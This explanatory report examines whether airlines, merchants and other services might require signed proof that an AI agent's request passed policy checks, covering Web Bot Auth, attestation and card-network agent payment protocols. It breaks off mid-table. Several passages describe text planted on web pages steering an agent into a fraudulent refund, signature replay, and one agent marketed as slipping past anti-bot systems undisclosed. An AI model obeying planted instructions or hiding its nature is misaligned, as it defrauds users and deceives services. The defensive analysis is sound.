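# Would Online Services Demand Proof That an AI Agent Is Governed Before Accepting Its Requests?

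## What a service would be asking an agent to prove

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for someone, such as filling in a form, buying a ticket or asking for a record. Its operator is the company or person that runs it and is responsible for it, and its user is the person or organisation it acts for. Much of this work ends in a request to a receiving service, which is a website, merchant, bank or public body that had no part in building the agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents built with the open-source framework OpenClaw that can check in to flights, work through customer-service systems and manage personal accounts on the open web.

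The receiving service sees little beyond the request itself. It could ask for proof of governance, meaning evidence attached to the request, which the service can check, that the request passed stated policy checks. A policy check tests a proposed action against stated rules before the agent takes it. People use similar words for evidence of quite different things, so a simple example helps distinguish them.

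### One refund, four questions

An agent asks an airline to cancel a customer's booking and refund the $640 to a different card from the one used to pay. The booking reference and surname are correct. The airline receives the same few lines of data whether the customer's old card has expired, a thief has got hold of the reference, or text planted on a web page has steered an honest customer's agent towards somebody else's card.

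It could ask about four things:

- Origin: which operator sent this?
- Authority: did the user allow it?
- Software: what program produced it?
- Policy: did this particular request, with this booking and this card, pass a stated check?

Only an answer to the policy question is proof of governance in the strict sense.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, make a similar distinction between who the agent is, what it may access and whether the action should occur. Two of the three work at eBay, and one of their examples is a refund. An agent has valid permission to issue the refund because it is within a set limit, but that permission doesn't establish whether the refund needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or whether it falls in a period when the company pays no refunds.

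### Keys, hashes and signed statements

Answers to all four questions usually arrive as digital signatures. To make signatures, an operator needs a matched pair of very large numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The operator's software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, a short string of data, and anyone who has the public key can test whether the signature fits the message. The test fails if even one digit of the card number changes on the way. In practice, only someone with the private key can make a signature that passes.

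A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a public formula computes from a message or file of any size. In practice, nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. A signed record can therefore identify a forty-page policy by its hash, and a later reader can check whether the policy they have is the same document.

The airline can learn that the holder of a certain private key signed exactly these bytes, but it still has to find out who the holder is. *CATP* (2026), which sets out a protocol for recording what agents had permission to do, requires the checking party to obtain the public key independently, because a key sent with the message cannot establish who has the right to sign. A signature also cannot supply missing facts, so a signed record that reads "refund approved" but omits the card number is no evidence about the card.

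An attestation is a signed statement about an agent, its software or a fact, made so that another party can check who stated it. Reid and colleagues' glossary defines it more strictly, as a verifiable claim about an agent (its model version, the bounds on its capabilities, its permissions, its guardrails), a tool or a piece of content "that a counterparty can use without trusting the issuer on its word". A signature alone can't meet that last condition, because an operator can sign a false statement and the signature will still be valid. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) distinguishes whether a statement comes from its supposed issuer, whether anyone has altered it since, whether it is acceptable under a given policy, whether it is enough evidence for the decision at hand, and what legal effect it has. A valid signature helps answer the first two questions.

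The glossary's examples of claims about agents also mostly describe the agent in general rather than individual actions. It is useful to know that an agent has certain guardrails, but that is not evidence that this refund went through them.

### What each yes leaves open

Suppose the airline first checks where the request came from. It can do this with Web Bot Auth, a draft standard under which an agent's web requests carry a signature. The airline then knows which travel-assistant company to complain to, but not whether the customer wanted a refund. *Provable Authority* (2026), which describes a commercial system for checking who may act for whom, acknowledges that a legitimate agent can act outside its scope.

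Now suppose the airline instead has proof of the user's authority, a signed permission to "manage my bookings". It may be unclear whether that includes sending the money to a new card. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, observe that a credential may permit a class of actions without recording the conditions its grantor had in mind. A narrower permission helps. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes how AP2, one of several protocols for purchases by agents, binds signed user mandates to a specific checkout. Yet in the tests that *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports, AP2's signed records remained valid even when the transaction no longer reflected what the user intended. *Provable Authority* also warns that a compromised program can misuse a valid delegation.

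A service can check what software an agent is running through remote attestation, in which a machine sends a distant party signed evidence of its software. The evidence often comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of the computer. But even if the airline learns that the request came from an unmodified copy of a well-known agent program, a thief could be running that copy, or it could be the customer's own copy and have read the web page with the planted card number.

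The last thing a service could ask for is proof that the request complied with a policy. If the stated rule is that a refund to a new card needs the user's confirmation within the past ten minutes, proof that this request passed is very useful to the airline. If the rule is only that refunds must stay under $1,000, the thief's $640 request passes as easily as the customer's. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) point out in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that a valid proof can accompany a wrong decision when the encoded rule doesn't match the rule the organisation meant. The check also may not cover the operator, the user's permission or the rest of the agent's software. A policy can include all of those as conditions, but the airline then learns about them secondhand, and the answers are only as reliable as whatever checked them.

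Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also give the most exact account of what a proof for one request has to tie together. They write a request as a list of seven items:

q = (id, α, res, c, pid, n, t)

In the airline case id identifies the agent, α is the action (cancel and refund), res is the booking, c is the context, such as the state of the session, pid is the exact version of the policy, n is a number good for one use, and t is the time. The relation that the proof must establish has four parts, where ∧ means "and":

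R = BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

Without the first part, one agent could present a proof made for another. Without the second, a proof obtained for a harmless seat change could be used for the refund. Without the third, a check made under one set of circumstances could count under another. Without the fourth, the proof would have nothing to do with the rules. The one-time number and the time let the receiving side refuse a proof it has already accepted.

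Their proof does not cover the agent's internal reasoning. It also cannot guarantee that the action someone later carries out is the one that passed the check, which the two researchers treat as an open problem. This gap should matter less to the airline than to most services, since the airline carries out the refund itself and can compare the request with the hash in the proof. The researchers' prototype covers only part of the relation and leaves out the binding to context.

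*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a similar kind of proof, produced by a different method. A wrapper program runs the agent behind a published guardrail, and for each input the hardware signs an attestation containing a hash of that input and the response. The attestation is evidence about one exchange rather than about the agent in general. It is also meant for the agent's own user, who checks it to confirm that an answer passed through the guardrail, whereas an airline would be checking an agent that sends it requests on someone else's behalf.

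### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues name three roles in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence against a policy and issues a result. The relying party applies its own policy to that result to decide what to do. In the refund case, the operator's machine is the attester and the airline is the relying party. The verifier could be a specialist firm or the airline itself, since one organisation can hold more than one role.

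This arrangement does not oblige the airline to pay or to refuse. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice one makes about that system. They give the hypothetical example of a bank's system refusing to transact with another system that it does not know to be in a good state. The choice also remains when single actions are checked. In the working deployment that *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes, the system signs a "deny" verdict that any party can recompute, and the relying party chooses whether to act on it. Bucci and Lu call confusing the decision with its enforcement a common source of governance failure.

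Kaul and colleagues propose that the check apply rules from three sources: the permission granted to the agent, rules signed by its owner, and a contract in which the receiving site declares what each action does and whether anyone can reverse it. The strictest verdict applies. An airline hardly needs an outsider's proof that a fare is refundable, because its own system holds the fare rules. Proof would be more useful for facts on the operator's side that the airline doesn't know: what the customer typed, what limits the agent was under, and whether anyone confirmed the new card.

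### Checks that answer something else

A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, is the wrong test here because the customer may have sent a program. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior leaders from the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore (2026) notes that bot defences can spot unusual traffic but cannot tell whether a legitimate customer asked the software to cancel a contract.

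Login credentials are slightly better evidence. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action. An agent working inside the customer's own browser may present the same cookies and device signals as the customer, so the airline might not know there was an agent to question.

Safety evaluations are less directly connected to the refund request. Testers run a model through a set of tasks and report how it behaved. Reid and colleagues warn that such results lose predictive value when the test conditions differ from the conditions of use, and even a faithful evaluation yields a failure rate rather than a judgment on one request. An audit examines the operator's procedures, perhaps against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems, but a company that passes can still send a bad refund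 request months later. Proof of governance is much narrower than an evaluation or an audit. It covers one request under one set of rules, so the agent's next request needs a new proof.

### Known partners and strangers

The airline needs less proof from an operator it already knows. If the request comes from a travel agency with a contract, the airline can issue the agency its own keys, require certain checks in the contract, inspect the agency's records and recover its losses. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that the parties share. Where one organisation runs every agent, it can impose its own controls. Where several organisations work under agreed rules, they rely on the agreement to trust each other. In open environments, nobody vouches for newcomers, and the default is distrust. The open group includes customer-facing services that handle refund disputes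 from anyone, and most of the controls Reid and colleagues list there restrict what the service's own agent can do.

Even when a service has a contract with a customer, it can lack evidence about how the customer's agent is governed. Li and Xia describe a company whose agent renews a cloud service through the provider's interface. The provider sees an authenticated request from a customer it knows, but not the employee's instruction or the limits on the agent. The customer can offer a log, but that log comes from the party whose account the provider has to judge. The provider can still bill or sue the customer. An airline dealing with an agent on a stranger's laptop may be unable to do either, so it has to rely more on proof.

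If a vendor's description of its market is right, demands for governance have appeared first among parties that know each other. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, a specification for agent-governance software, lists agent identity and control over an agent's use of tools as requirements that regulated buyers set before they connect agents to live data. Those buyers are admitting agents to their own systems, which is a different situation from an airline rejecting an unknown agent because it can't prove it is governed.

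### What public schemes require so far

No public scheme found by early December 2026 requires an agent to prove, as a condition of access, that each request was checked against a policy. This finding does not cover private contracts or enterprise sign-on systems, which could include such a requirement.

The payment industry is still working mainly on identification. It calls this Know Your Agent (KYA), which means vetting agents and tracing each one to a validated operator. Ant International (2026) announced on 10 September that it had begun work with Mastercard and Visa on a shared KYA framework for onboarding and identifying agents, with each network keeping its own verification and decision processes. EMVCo, the card industry's specifications body, put a framework for agentic payments out for public review until 30 September, but said only that it "may consider" KYA capabilities in later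 publications. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reported on 20 November that Visa, BILL, Billtrust and Kinexys by J.P. Morgan were testing KYA controls in pilots.

Proposals for checks on individual actions go well beyond this. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes attaching to an agent's action a proof that it satisfies an agreed formal policy. The receiver could check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computation. *AIGA* (2026), a draft posted with the IETF, is more sweeping. It would sort agents into risk tiers, have a regional authority run a service to approve their actions, and have internet providers and cloud companies enforce quarantine lists. A medium-risk agent, such as a trading bot, would have to run on certified hardware or in a TEE and check in every five minutes. No airline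 or other service now applies either proposal.

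## Signed requests that show where an agent comes from

Each web request carries a User-Agent string, a line of text naming the browser or bot, but the sender can put anything in it. Many sites therefore also compare the sender's network address with lists that known operators publish. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the IETF working group's draft of Web Bot Auth, explains why checking addresses works badly. Operators often rent their addresses from cloud companies, so an address may reveal little about who is using it. A dedicated block of addresses is expensive and can have a bad reputation from earlier owners. An operator could instead agree on a secret password with individual sites, but could hardly do so with every site on the web.

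DataDome, which sells protection against bots, counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of a Meta bot and 7.9 million that falsely used the name ChatGPT-User. These are a small share of the traffic. Perplexity's crawler had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4% of the requests made in its name. DataDome also sent requests from fake agents to about 700,000 of the most visited websites, and most let them in. That may not matter for a public news page, but it would matter if the agent were requesting an airline refund.

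### From the key to the check

Web Bot Auth applies HTTP Message Signatures, a general IETF standard for signing parts of a web request, to bots and agents. It works in four steps:

1. The operator makes a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a small file, called a key directory, on its own website.
2. The agent signs chosen parts of its request with the private key. It adds the signature to the request, along with the web address that leads to the key directory.
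3. The receiving service, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the directory and finds the public key. It keeps a copy, so most later requests need no fetch.
4. It tests the signature against the request that arrived.

The operator and the service need no earlier contact. The airline may never have heard of the travel-assistant company before its first request.

The signature travels in three headers, which are lines of data that come before the content of a web request. Meunier and Major give a sample in which an agent fetches a page from a placeholder site:

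| Header | What the sample contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The signer's web address | Shows where to find the public key |
| Signature-Input | `"@authority" "signature-agent"`, `created=1700000000`, `expires=1700011111`, a key identifier and the tag `web-bot-auth` | Lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, its start and end times, and the key to use |
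| Signature | A string of characters | The signature itself |

The two times count seconds from the start of 1970, so the sample signature is valid for 11,111 seconds, or a little over three hours. The service uses the key identifier, a hash of the public key, to pick the right key from a directory that holds several. The tag distinguishes a Web Bot Auth signature from one made for another purpose.

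Meunier and Major use the address of the key directory as the agent's identity, rather than the key itself, because operators replace their keys from time to time. An operator publishes the new key beside the old one and later removes the old one, and the airline still recognises the operator by the address. The address is only a claim until the service finds a key there that verifies the signature, and Meunier and Major forbid services to attach any policy to it before then.

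The service also has to remember which address each key came from. In November 2025 Jonathan Hoyland told the working group that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own address, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). A service that remembered only the keys could therefore credit a request to the wrong operator. The current draft requires services to look up the address and key together. It also recommends that the directory include a signature made with each key it lists, to show that the key's holder took part.

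### What the signature covers

A minimal Web Bot Auth signature covers the host (the site's name) and the header that points to the key directory. It doesn't cover the method (whether the agent is fetching or submitting something), the path (which page or function it requests) or the body (the content it submits). In the refund case, the new card number would probably be in the body, so this signature wouldn't protect it.

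An agent can also sign the method, the path and the search terms in the address, and it can protect the body by adding and signing a hash of it. Meunier and Major recommend covering the method and path for agents that want a narrower signature, but an agent that omits them still conforms. They don't require the hash because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and every agent would have to hold the whole body in memory before sending it. Making the hash optional is sensible for a search crawler but a poor fit for an agent that moves money.

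The narrow default allows replay, in which somebody who has seen one signed request attaches its signature to a different request to the same site. The signature will pass until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. At that limit, a signature the travel assistant made for a flight search at 9 a.m. would still be valid on somebody else's refund request at 8 p.m. It would fail at another airline because it covers the host. Encryption also keeps most outsiders from seeing the request, so the risk comes mainly from systems that handle it unencrypted, such as a proxy. The default signature lacks the tie to one particular request that Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández require of a proof.

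A service can reduce the risk by requiring a nonce, or one-time number. To reject reused numbers, it must record each one and check the record across all its servers. The draft lets the service decide whether to require a nonce. Meunier and Major also describe an arrangement that requires less work, in which the service checks one signature and then issues a temporary pass for later requests, but a thief can steal the pass.

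Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer close to the work, wrote to the IETF's HTTP group that he and Hoyland were concerned that the mechanism "may be insufficient for the security of the use case". They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, which would make a copied signature useless on another connection. The September 2026 draft instead works entirely within the web request, so that operators and sites can adopt it without changing their encryption software.

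The draft also defines no way to revoke a key immediately. An operator whose key has leaked can remove it from the directory but can't use the protocol to warn services, which go on accepting the key until their stored copies of the directory expire. Copies of the sample directory last one day. If the directory doesn't respond when a service tries to refresh its copy, the service has to keep the old copy, because otherwise one outage at an operator would disable all of that operator's agents.

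### How a service can ask for a signature

The nearest existing mechanism for demanding proof is the Accept-Signature field. When an unsigned request arrives, the service can refuse it with a "403 Forbidden" response and use this field to describe the signature it wants. The agent can then sign the request and resend it. The service can ask for a nonce and for a signature over additional headers. If it receives the same signature too often, it can respond with "429 Too Many Requests" and ask for a new one. An airline could use this exchange to obtain a single-use signature that covers the whole refund request, including the card.

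In principle, the same exchange could carry other evidence. Meunier and Major mention an agent that states its intent in a header that it signs, but they define no header for the result of a policy check. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, rules out defining a vocabulary for what bots intend to do.

Deciding who should receive the 403 response is harder. People's browsers don't sign their requests, so an airline that refused every unsigned refund request would turn away its human customers too. If it demands signatures only from agents, it has to recognise them first, and an agent that passes for a person won't be asked for one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, lists six whose traffic already resembles a person's because they identify themselves as a Chrome-like browser and connect from home or local addresses.

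Meunier and Major write that a service learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request. The sender may be a person or a program, and may not be trying to hide. They add that the draft gives a service no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently, although the service may do so for its own reasons. The charter excludes techniques for detecting bots that do not take part.

A demand for signatures would be easier to enforce on an interface that only software uses, because it would not block any human customers. But the IETF charter also excludes interfaces between programs and between agents. The group is writing standards for sites that mainly serve people, so an airline's public booking page is in scope, but the interface travel agencies use to exchange data with the airline is not.

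### A harmful request with a valid signature

Suppose the travel assistant's operator is a known company with a long record, and the assistant's signature covers the whole refund request, expires within a minute and contains a fresh nonce. The signature would still pass every test if planted text on a web page had steered the agent into requesting the fraudulent $640 refund.

This is consistent with what Meunier and Major aimed to provide. A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the message. In their account, it is not evidence of who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. They leave those questions to the service's policy.

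The airline can still record the request under a name that others can't easily fake, complain to the operator, limit its traffic or block it. An operator that wants to keep doing business with airlines has a reason to investigate. But all of this happens after the refund, unless the airline already distrusts the operator.

Blocking an address also shuts out every customer who uses the travel assistant, because the address normally stands for the whole service. The protocol doesn't authenticate users, and Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would expose personal information and make that person easy to track. An operator with no reputation to protect can abandon its address and set up another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because its purpose is to help honest operators who want services to recognise them. An airline therefore learns much more from the signature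 of a company it has dealt with for a year than from the signature of a new one.

A valid signature doesn't even show that an AI agent wrote the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity, and explores ways to verify that a model took part. This gap matters less to the airline, because a fraudulent refund costs the same whether a model or a script requested it.

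Signatures are also harder to interpret when a request passes through several systems. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent fetches a page through another company's remote browser. The agent and the browser each sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. The site can then tell that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, because the draft leaves delegation to later work.

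### What operators can add about themselves

A site learns little about an unfamiliar operator from an address and a key. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that each operator also publish a "card", a short file describing its bot. The fields include the bot's name, a contact address, the bot's purpose, the expected number of requests, and which parts of a site's published rules for crawlers the bot follows. Another field states whether a user's action triggers the requests or the bot scans sites on its own.

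The operator writes the card, and nearly all fields are optional. A service could check some of them against what it observes, such as the rate of requests. None of the fields covers what the agent is allowed to do for its user or what policy checks it passes, so a completed card would not help the airline judge the refund.

Guerreiro and colleagues also describe a registry, which is a list of links to cards. Anyone could publish one, even as a file in a public code repository, and services could choose which lists to use. The proposal sets no test that operators must pass to be listed, so the value of a listing depends on the admission rules of whoever keeps the list.

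Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, already keeps a list of what it calls signed agents, a category it introduced in *The age of agents*. To qualify, an agent must generally act under the direction of end users, its platform must sign its requests, and it must comply with Cloudflare's policy. This connects a signature to a standard of conduct, but a website that uses the list is relying on Cloudflare's judgment. The policy also applies to the agent in general, so being on the list is no evidence that the agent checked a particular refund.

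An individual's draft posted with the IETF argues that many people and small organisations who run agents can't practically host the key directory that even the basic scheme requires, and that without one, services can't tell their legitimate traffic from abuse. It proposes that registry operators host directories for many of them at once.

### Who signs and who checks

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* has the best count of agents that sign their requests, though that count is already out of date. Of the 30 agents it covers, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did so. The researchers found no documentation that 21 of the agents disclose by default that they are AI. BrowserUse's developer advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

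More companies have since begun to sign requests. The security company CHEQ reports that Shopify announced support in May 2026 and that Google started signing requests from its bots and crawlers in June. Lumar, a company that tests websites, says in its *Web Bot Auth directory* that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Browser signs requests by default. Visa uses the same kind of signature in its scheme for shopping agents.

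Most signature checking seems to happen at companies that stand between websites and their visitors. Lumar names Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai as verifiers, and *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, adds Amazon's web firewall. A website behind one of them can use its check without building its own. Akamai lets its customers choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a request with a valid signature.

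These lists show that the technology works at large companies, but not how much of the web uses it. Lumar calls it "still niche on the open web". In *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, Cloudflare researchers Jesus and Morrison describe a 2026 scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding those that agents have little reason to visit. The scan looked for key directories, among other things, but they gave no figure for them. Such a figure would mostly count organisations that send out bots, since a site that only receives requests doesn't need a directory. No 2026 study found by early December measures how many sites check signatures or how many refuse agents that don't sign.

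The clearest sign of pressure to sign requests is that signing can earn an agent better treatment. According to CHEQ, Shopify's authenticated bots and agents qualify for higher rate limits and for certain actions. A service can offer such terms without identifying every unsigned agent, because the terms give agents a reason to identify themselves. Rewarding signed requests also avoids refusing human customers by mistake.

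### An unfinished standard

Companies have moved faster than the standards process. The IETF approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025, with a plan to send the signature standard for final review by the end of April 2026. The group missed that date and did not adopt the text as a group document until 1 September, according to the IETF's history of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Lumar lists a further revision dated 29 October.

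Part of the delay came from disagreement over what problem the group was solving. At the November 2025 meeting, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the documents and asked for the use cases first, according to the IETF minutes. Campbell suggested that mutual TLS, in which both sides identify themselves when they open an encrypted connection, would take fewer resources. Kevin O'Connor expected the overall effect on the web to be negative. The chairs dropped the detailed proposals from that session and returned to the background. The group still scheduled half an hour for use cases at an interim meeting in April 2026, according to slides published by the IETF (2026).

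Thomson thought the underlying issue was reputation and the ability to offer bots better service. But the group's charter excludes tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots, so the group is building only a stable name to which companies such as Cloudflare can attach a reputation.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026) have since proposed a rival approach in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. Their system would let a site distinguish wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit how much it receives, without linking a request to a specific sender. The IETF (2026) agenda for the group's July meeting gave this proposal and the signature draft 40 minutes each.

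Anonymity would appeal to someone browsing an airline's fares, because the site could control the load on its servers without learning whose software each visitor uses. If an agent asked for a refund to a new card, the airline would probably want a company it could hold responsible, so it would need a request it could trace to a sender.

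## Card-network protocols and rules for purchases by agents

A merchant that takes a card payment can rely on more than a signed web request. The card issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, the acquirer is the company that handles the merchant's card payments, and a network such as Visa or Mastercard sets rules for both. If a customer says they never authorised a charge, the issuer usually refunds them and can then recover the money from the merchant through the acquirer, which is called a chargeback. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) that the merchant can prevent a chargeback by producing enough evidence that the customer authorised the payment. It isn't obvious what that evidence should be when an agent placed the order.

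The networks have since published protocols that attach signed evidence to a purchase, and Visa has added rules on agents to its rulebook. Most of the protocols are optional for merchants, and some are still drafts. The rules leave much of the risk with the merchant.

### What a merchant checks under Visa's protocol

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare in October 2025. Visa must first approve an agent, which then signs its web requests much as it would under Web Bot Auth. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes checking that signature as the merchant's main task.

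The signature in Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* covers more than the minimal one in Web Bot Auth. According to the project description, it includes timestamps and a session identifier, which let a merchant reject a copied signature. It is also valid only for one merchant's domain and one kind of operation, either browsing or payment. A signature copied from an agent looking at an airline's fares should therefore fail at the checkout.

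The agent can send three kinds of information, which Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* lists:

- Agent intent indicates that a trusted agent wants to look up or buy a specific product.
- Consumer recognition indicates whether the customer has an account with the merchant or has dealt with it before.
- Payment information is optional, and lets the agent supply payment data in a form that suits the merchant's checkout.

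An airline, for example, would want to recognize the consumer behind an agent so that it can credit the right frequent-flyer account. Mastercard gives merchants a similar list of tests: whether their systems validate the agent's signature, link the customer's ID token to an account, and check that the payment credential matches its signed hash.

Visa describes the protocol as a way to verify that an agent is legitimate and has the user's permission. The signature is good evidence that Visa has approved the agent. It is weaker evidence of permission, because it is made with the agent's key, not the customer's. The merchant relies on Visa and the operator to have obtained the customer's consent.

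*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, makes the stronger claim that the protocol itself rejects a purchase above the customer's limit. Visa instead runs that check in its payment network, so a merchant that verifies only the agent's signature does not learn how much the customer agreed to spend.

In June 2026 Visa announced an Agentic Directory of agents and merchants that it has verified as legitimate. A merchant can check it when a request comes from an unfamiliar operator, and an agent can check it to avoid fake shops. Like a place on Cloudflare's list of signed agents, a listing is evidence about an agent in general, not about a particular purchase.

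Agents have used both the protocol and the directory to buy things from real merchants. Visa (2026) announced on 2 July that agents had completed purchases in Europe at merchants including lastminute.com and Frasers, using cards from more than 30 issuers. It did not publish the number of purchases. Lastminute.com's chief executive, Alessandro Petazzi, spoke of being able to "pilot this seriously" and called it "early days".

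### What the user signs

Two other schemes directly record the customer's permission as a signed user authorisation, a cryptographic record of what an agent may do and within what limits.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It now develops AP2 with the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which are private keys that users unlock on their phone or computer with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. According to AP2's documentation, the problem is that payment systems are designed on the assumption that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website.

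AP2 replaces the user's click with two signed records, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers the payment. The agent fills in both, but AP2 requires it to get the signatures through a "Trusted Surface", an interface that shows the user what they are approving.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* contains a hash of a checkout document that the merchant has already signed. If an airline offers a ticket at $184 and later raises the price in the document to $214, the document's hash will no longer match the one in the mandate. The mandate also has an expiry time and can include constraints, so a user who won't be present for the purchase can set limits in advance.

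AP2 requires every party, even one that is itself an AI agent, to validate mandates in deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that always gives the same result for the same input. Text planted on a web page might lead a model to treat $240 as within a $200 limit, but it would not affect a numerical comparison in code.

The second scheme is Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and designed to work with AP2. According to the project's own description, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, the scheme is meant to provide evidence that an agent acted within the scope a human delegated. The specification is a draft, version 0.1.

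A Verifiable Intent record has three layers. According to Legal Context Protocol, a third-party site that summarises such schemes, the card issuer signs the first layer, which ties the customer's identity to a payment card and lasts about a year. The customer signs the second, which sets limits such as a maximum amount. The agent adds the third when it acts. Anyone checking the record can trace the signatures from the agent back to the customer and then to the card issuer.

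The format also lets the holder reveal some entries and withhold others without breaking the signatures. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* explains that no single participant sees the full record. This protects the customer's privacy and may save them money, since an airline that knew the customer would pay $200 could raise a $184 fare to $199.

If the customer is present, the Verifiable Intent record confirms that they approved the contents of the basket. If the agent is acting alone, the record gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for another confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*. The merchant can therefore ask for confirmation even when the authorisation is valid.

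### A ticket for no more than $200

A customer on holiday in Cancún might ask an agent to buy a ticket home to Chicago for Sunday, for no more than $200. They would be at the beach when the agent found one, so they wouldn't approve the final choice. This example combines Visa's systems with an AP2 authorisation, which is possible because Visa designed its protocol to work alongside other protocols.

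1. The customer uses a passkey to sign the route, the date, the $200 limit and an expiry time. Visa receives the payment instructions.
2. The agent searches the airline's website with signed requests. The airline tests the signature, finds the agent in Visa's directory and shows it the fares.
3. The agent picks a ticket for $184. The airline signs a checkout document with the flight and price, and the agent ties the customer's authorisation to that document.
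4. The agent asks Visa for a token, a substitute for the card number. Visa compares this request with the customer's instructions. A request for $184 passes, and one for $214 would fail.
5. The airline submits the token for payment. Visa compares the airline's request with the agent's earlier one, so the airline can't charge $284 for the $184 ticket.
6. The card issuer receives the payment request and decides whether to approve it, as it would for any other purchase.

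The two comparisons follow Visa's account of its Intelligent Commerce service. Visa's *Security and Trust* has a similar example, in which a customer wants a pair of shoes for no more than $100 and the network checks the purchase in real time.

Each party can check a different part of the purchase. The airline knows the exact flight and that a recognised agent ordered it. Visa knows the limit and the amount. The card issuer knows the account and whether the customer authenticated the instructions. The authorisation doesn't give any of them the customer's conversation with the agent or the agent's reasons for choosing this flight.

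Suppose the $184 ticket has a one-hour connection in Dallas, during which the passenger must clear customs and recheck a suitcase. The law firm Goodwin uses a similar connection in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) to show how an agent can follow every instruction and still buy a ticket that is of little use. The agent is genuine, the customer gave permission, and the price is under the limit, but the customer didn't think to mention connections.

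An operator could reduce this risk by showing the customer each purchase first. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, prompts the user to approve every purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID. The approval covers the merchant, items, amount and delivery details, and the wallet prompts the user again if any important detail changes. The customer in Cancún could then have noticed the short connection, but would also have had to look at their phone. Goodwin points out that reviewing each purchase reduces risk but makes the product less attractive.

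### Which rules are in force

Visa's rules on agents date from 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). A company that lets users place orders through agents must register with Visa. Goodwin says the company must also verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that reflect them, and keep records.

Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of these rules, covering the October 2026 edition of the rulebook. Chargeflow helps merchants fight disputes, so it has a reason to stress the risks. Before storing a card or acting on instructions, the operator must obtain the cardholder's consent and check their identity. The instructions must have an expiry date, and the agent may buy only within the cardholder's criteria. The agent must also use the token and pass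 the cardholder's details to the merchant. An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days.

Another rule makes the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered operator's agent does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. Visa can also disqualify an operator from the programme.

Mastercard sets its requirements for agents through a programme called Agent Pay. FBT Gibbons' lawyers found nothing about agents in its public Transaction Processing Rules. Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce* reports that Mastercard registers and verifies each agent under the programme before it can transact on the network. A registered agent pays with an "agentic token", a card credential tied to that agent. Merchants can accept the token through their ordinary card fields, and the companies that filter merchants' web traffic can check the agent's signature for them.

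This makes Mastercard's position harder for outsiders to determine. FBT Gibbons' lawyers conclude that Visa now has an explicit rule for disputes over agents' purchases, while Mastercard still relies on rules written for human buyers.

Several of the other schemes are not yet binding on anyone. In April Visa (2026) announced Intelligent Commerce Connect, a single integration that lets merchants and agent developers use several protocols, and Chargeflow still described it as a pilot in November. By early December 2026 the main schemes stood as follows:

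| Scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| Visa's rules on agents | In force since April 2026 |
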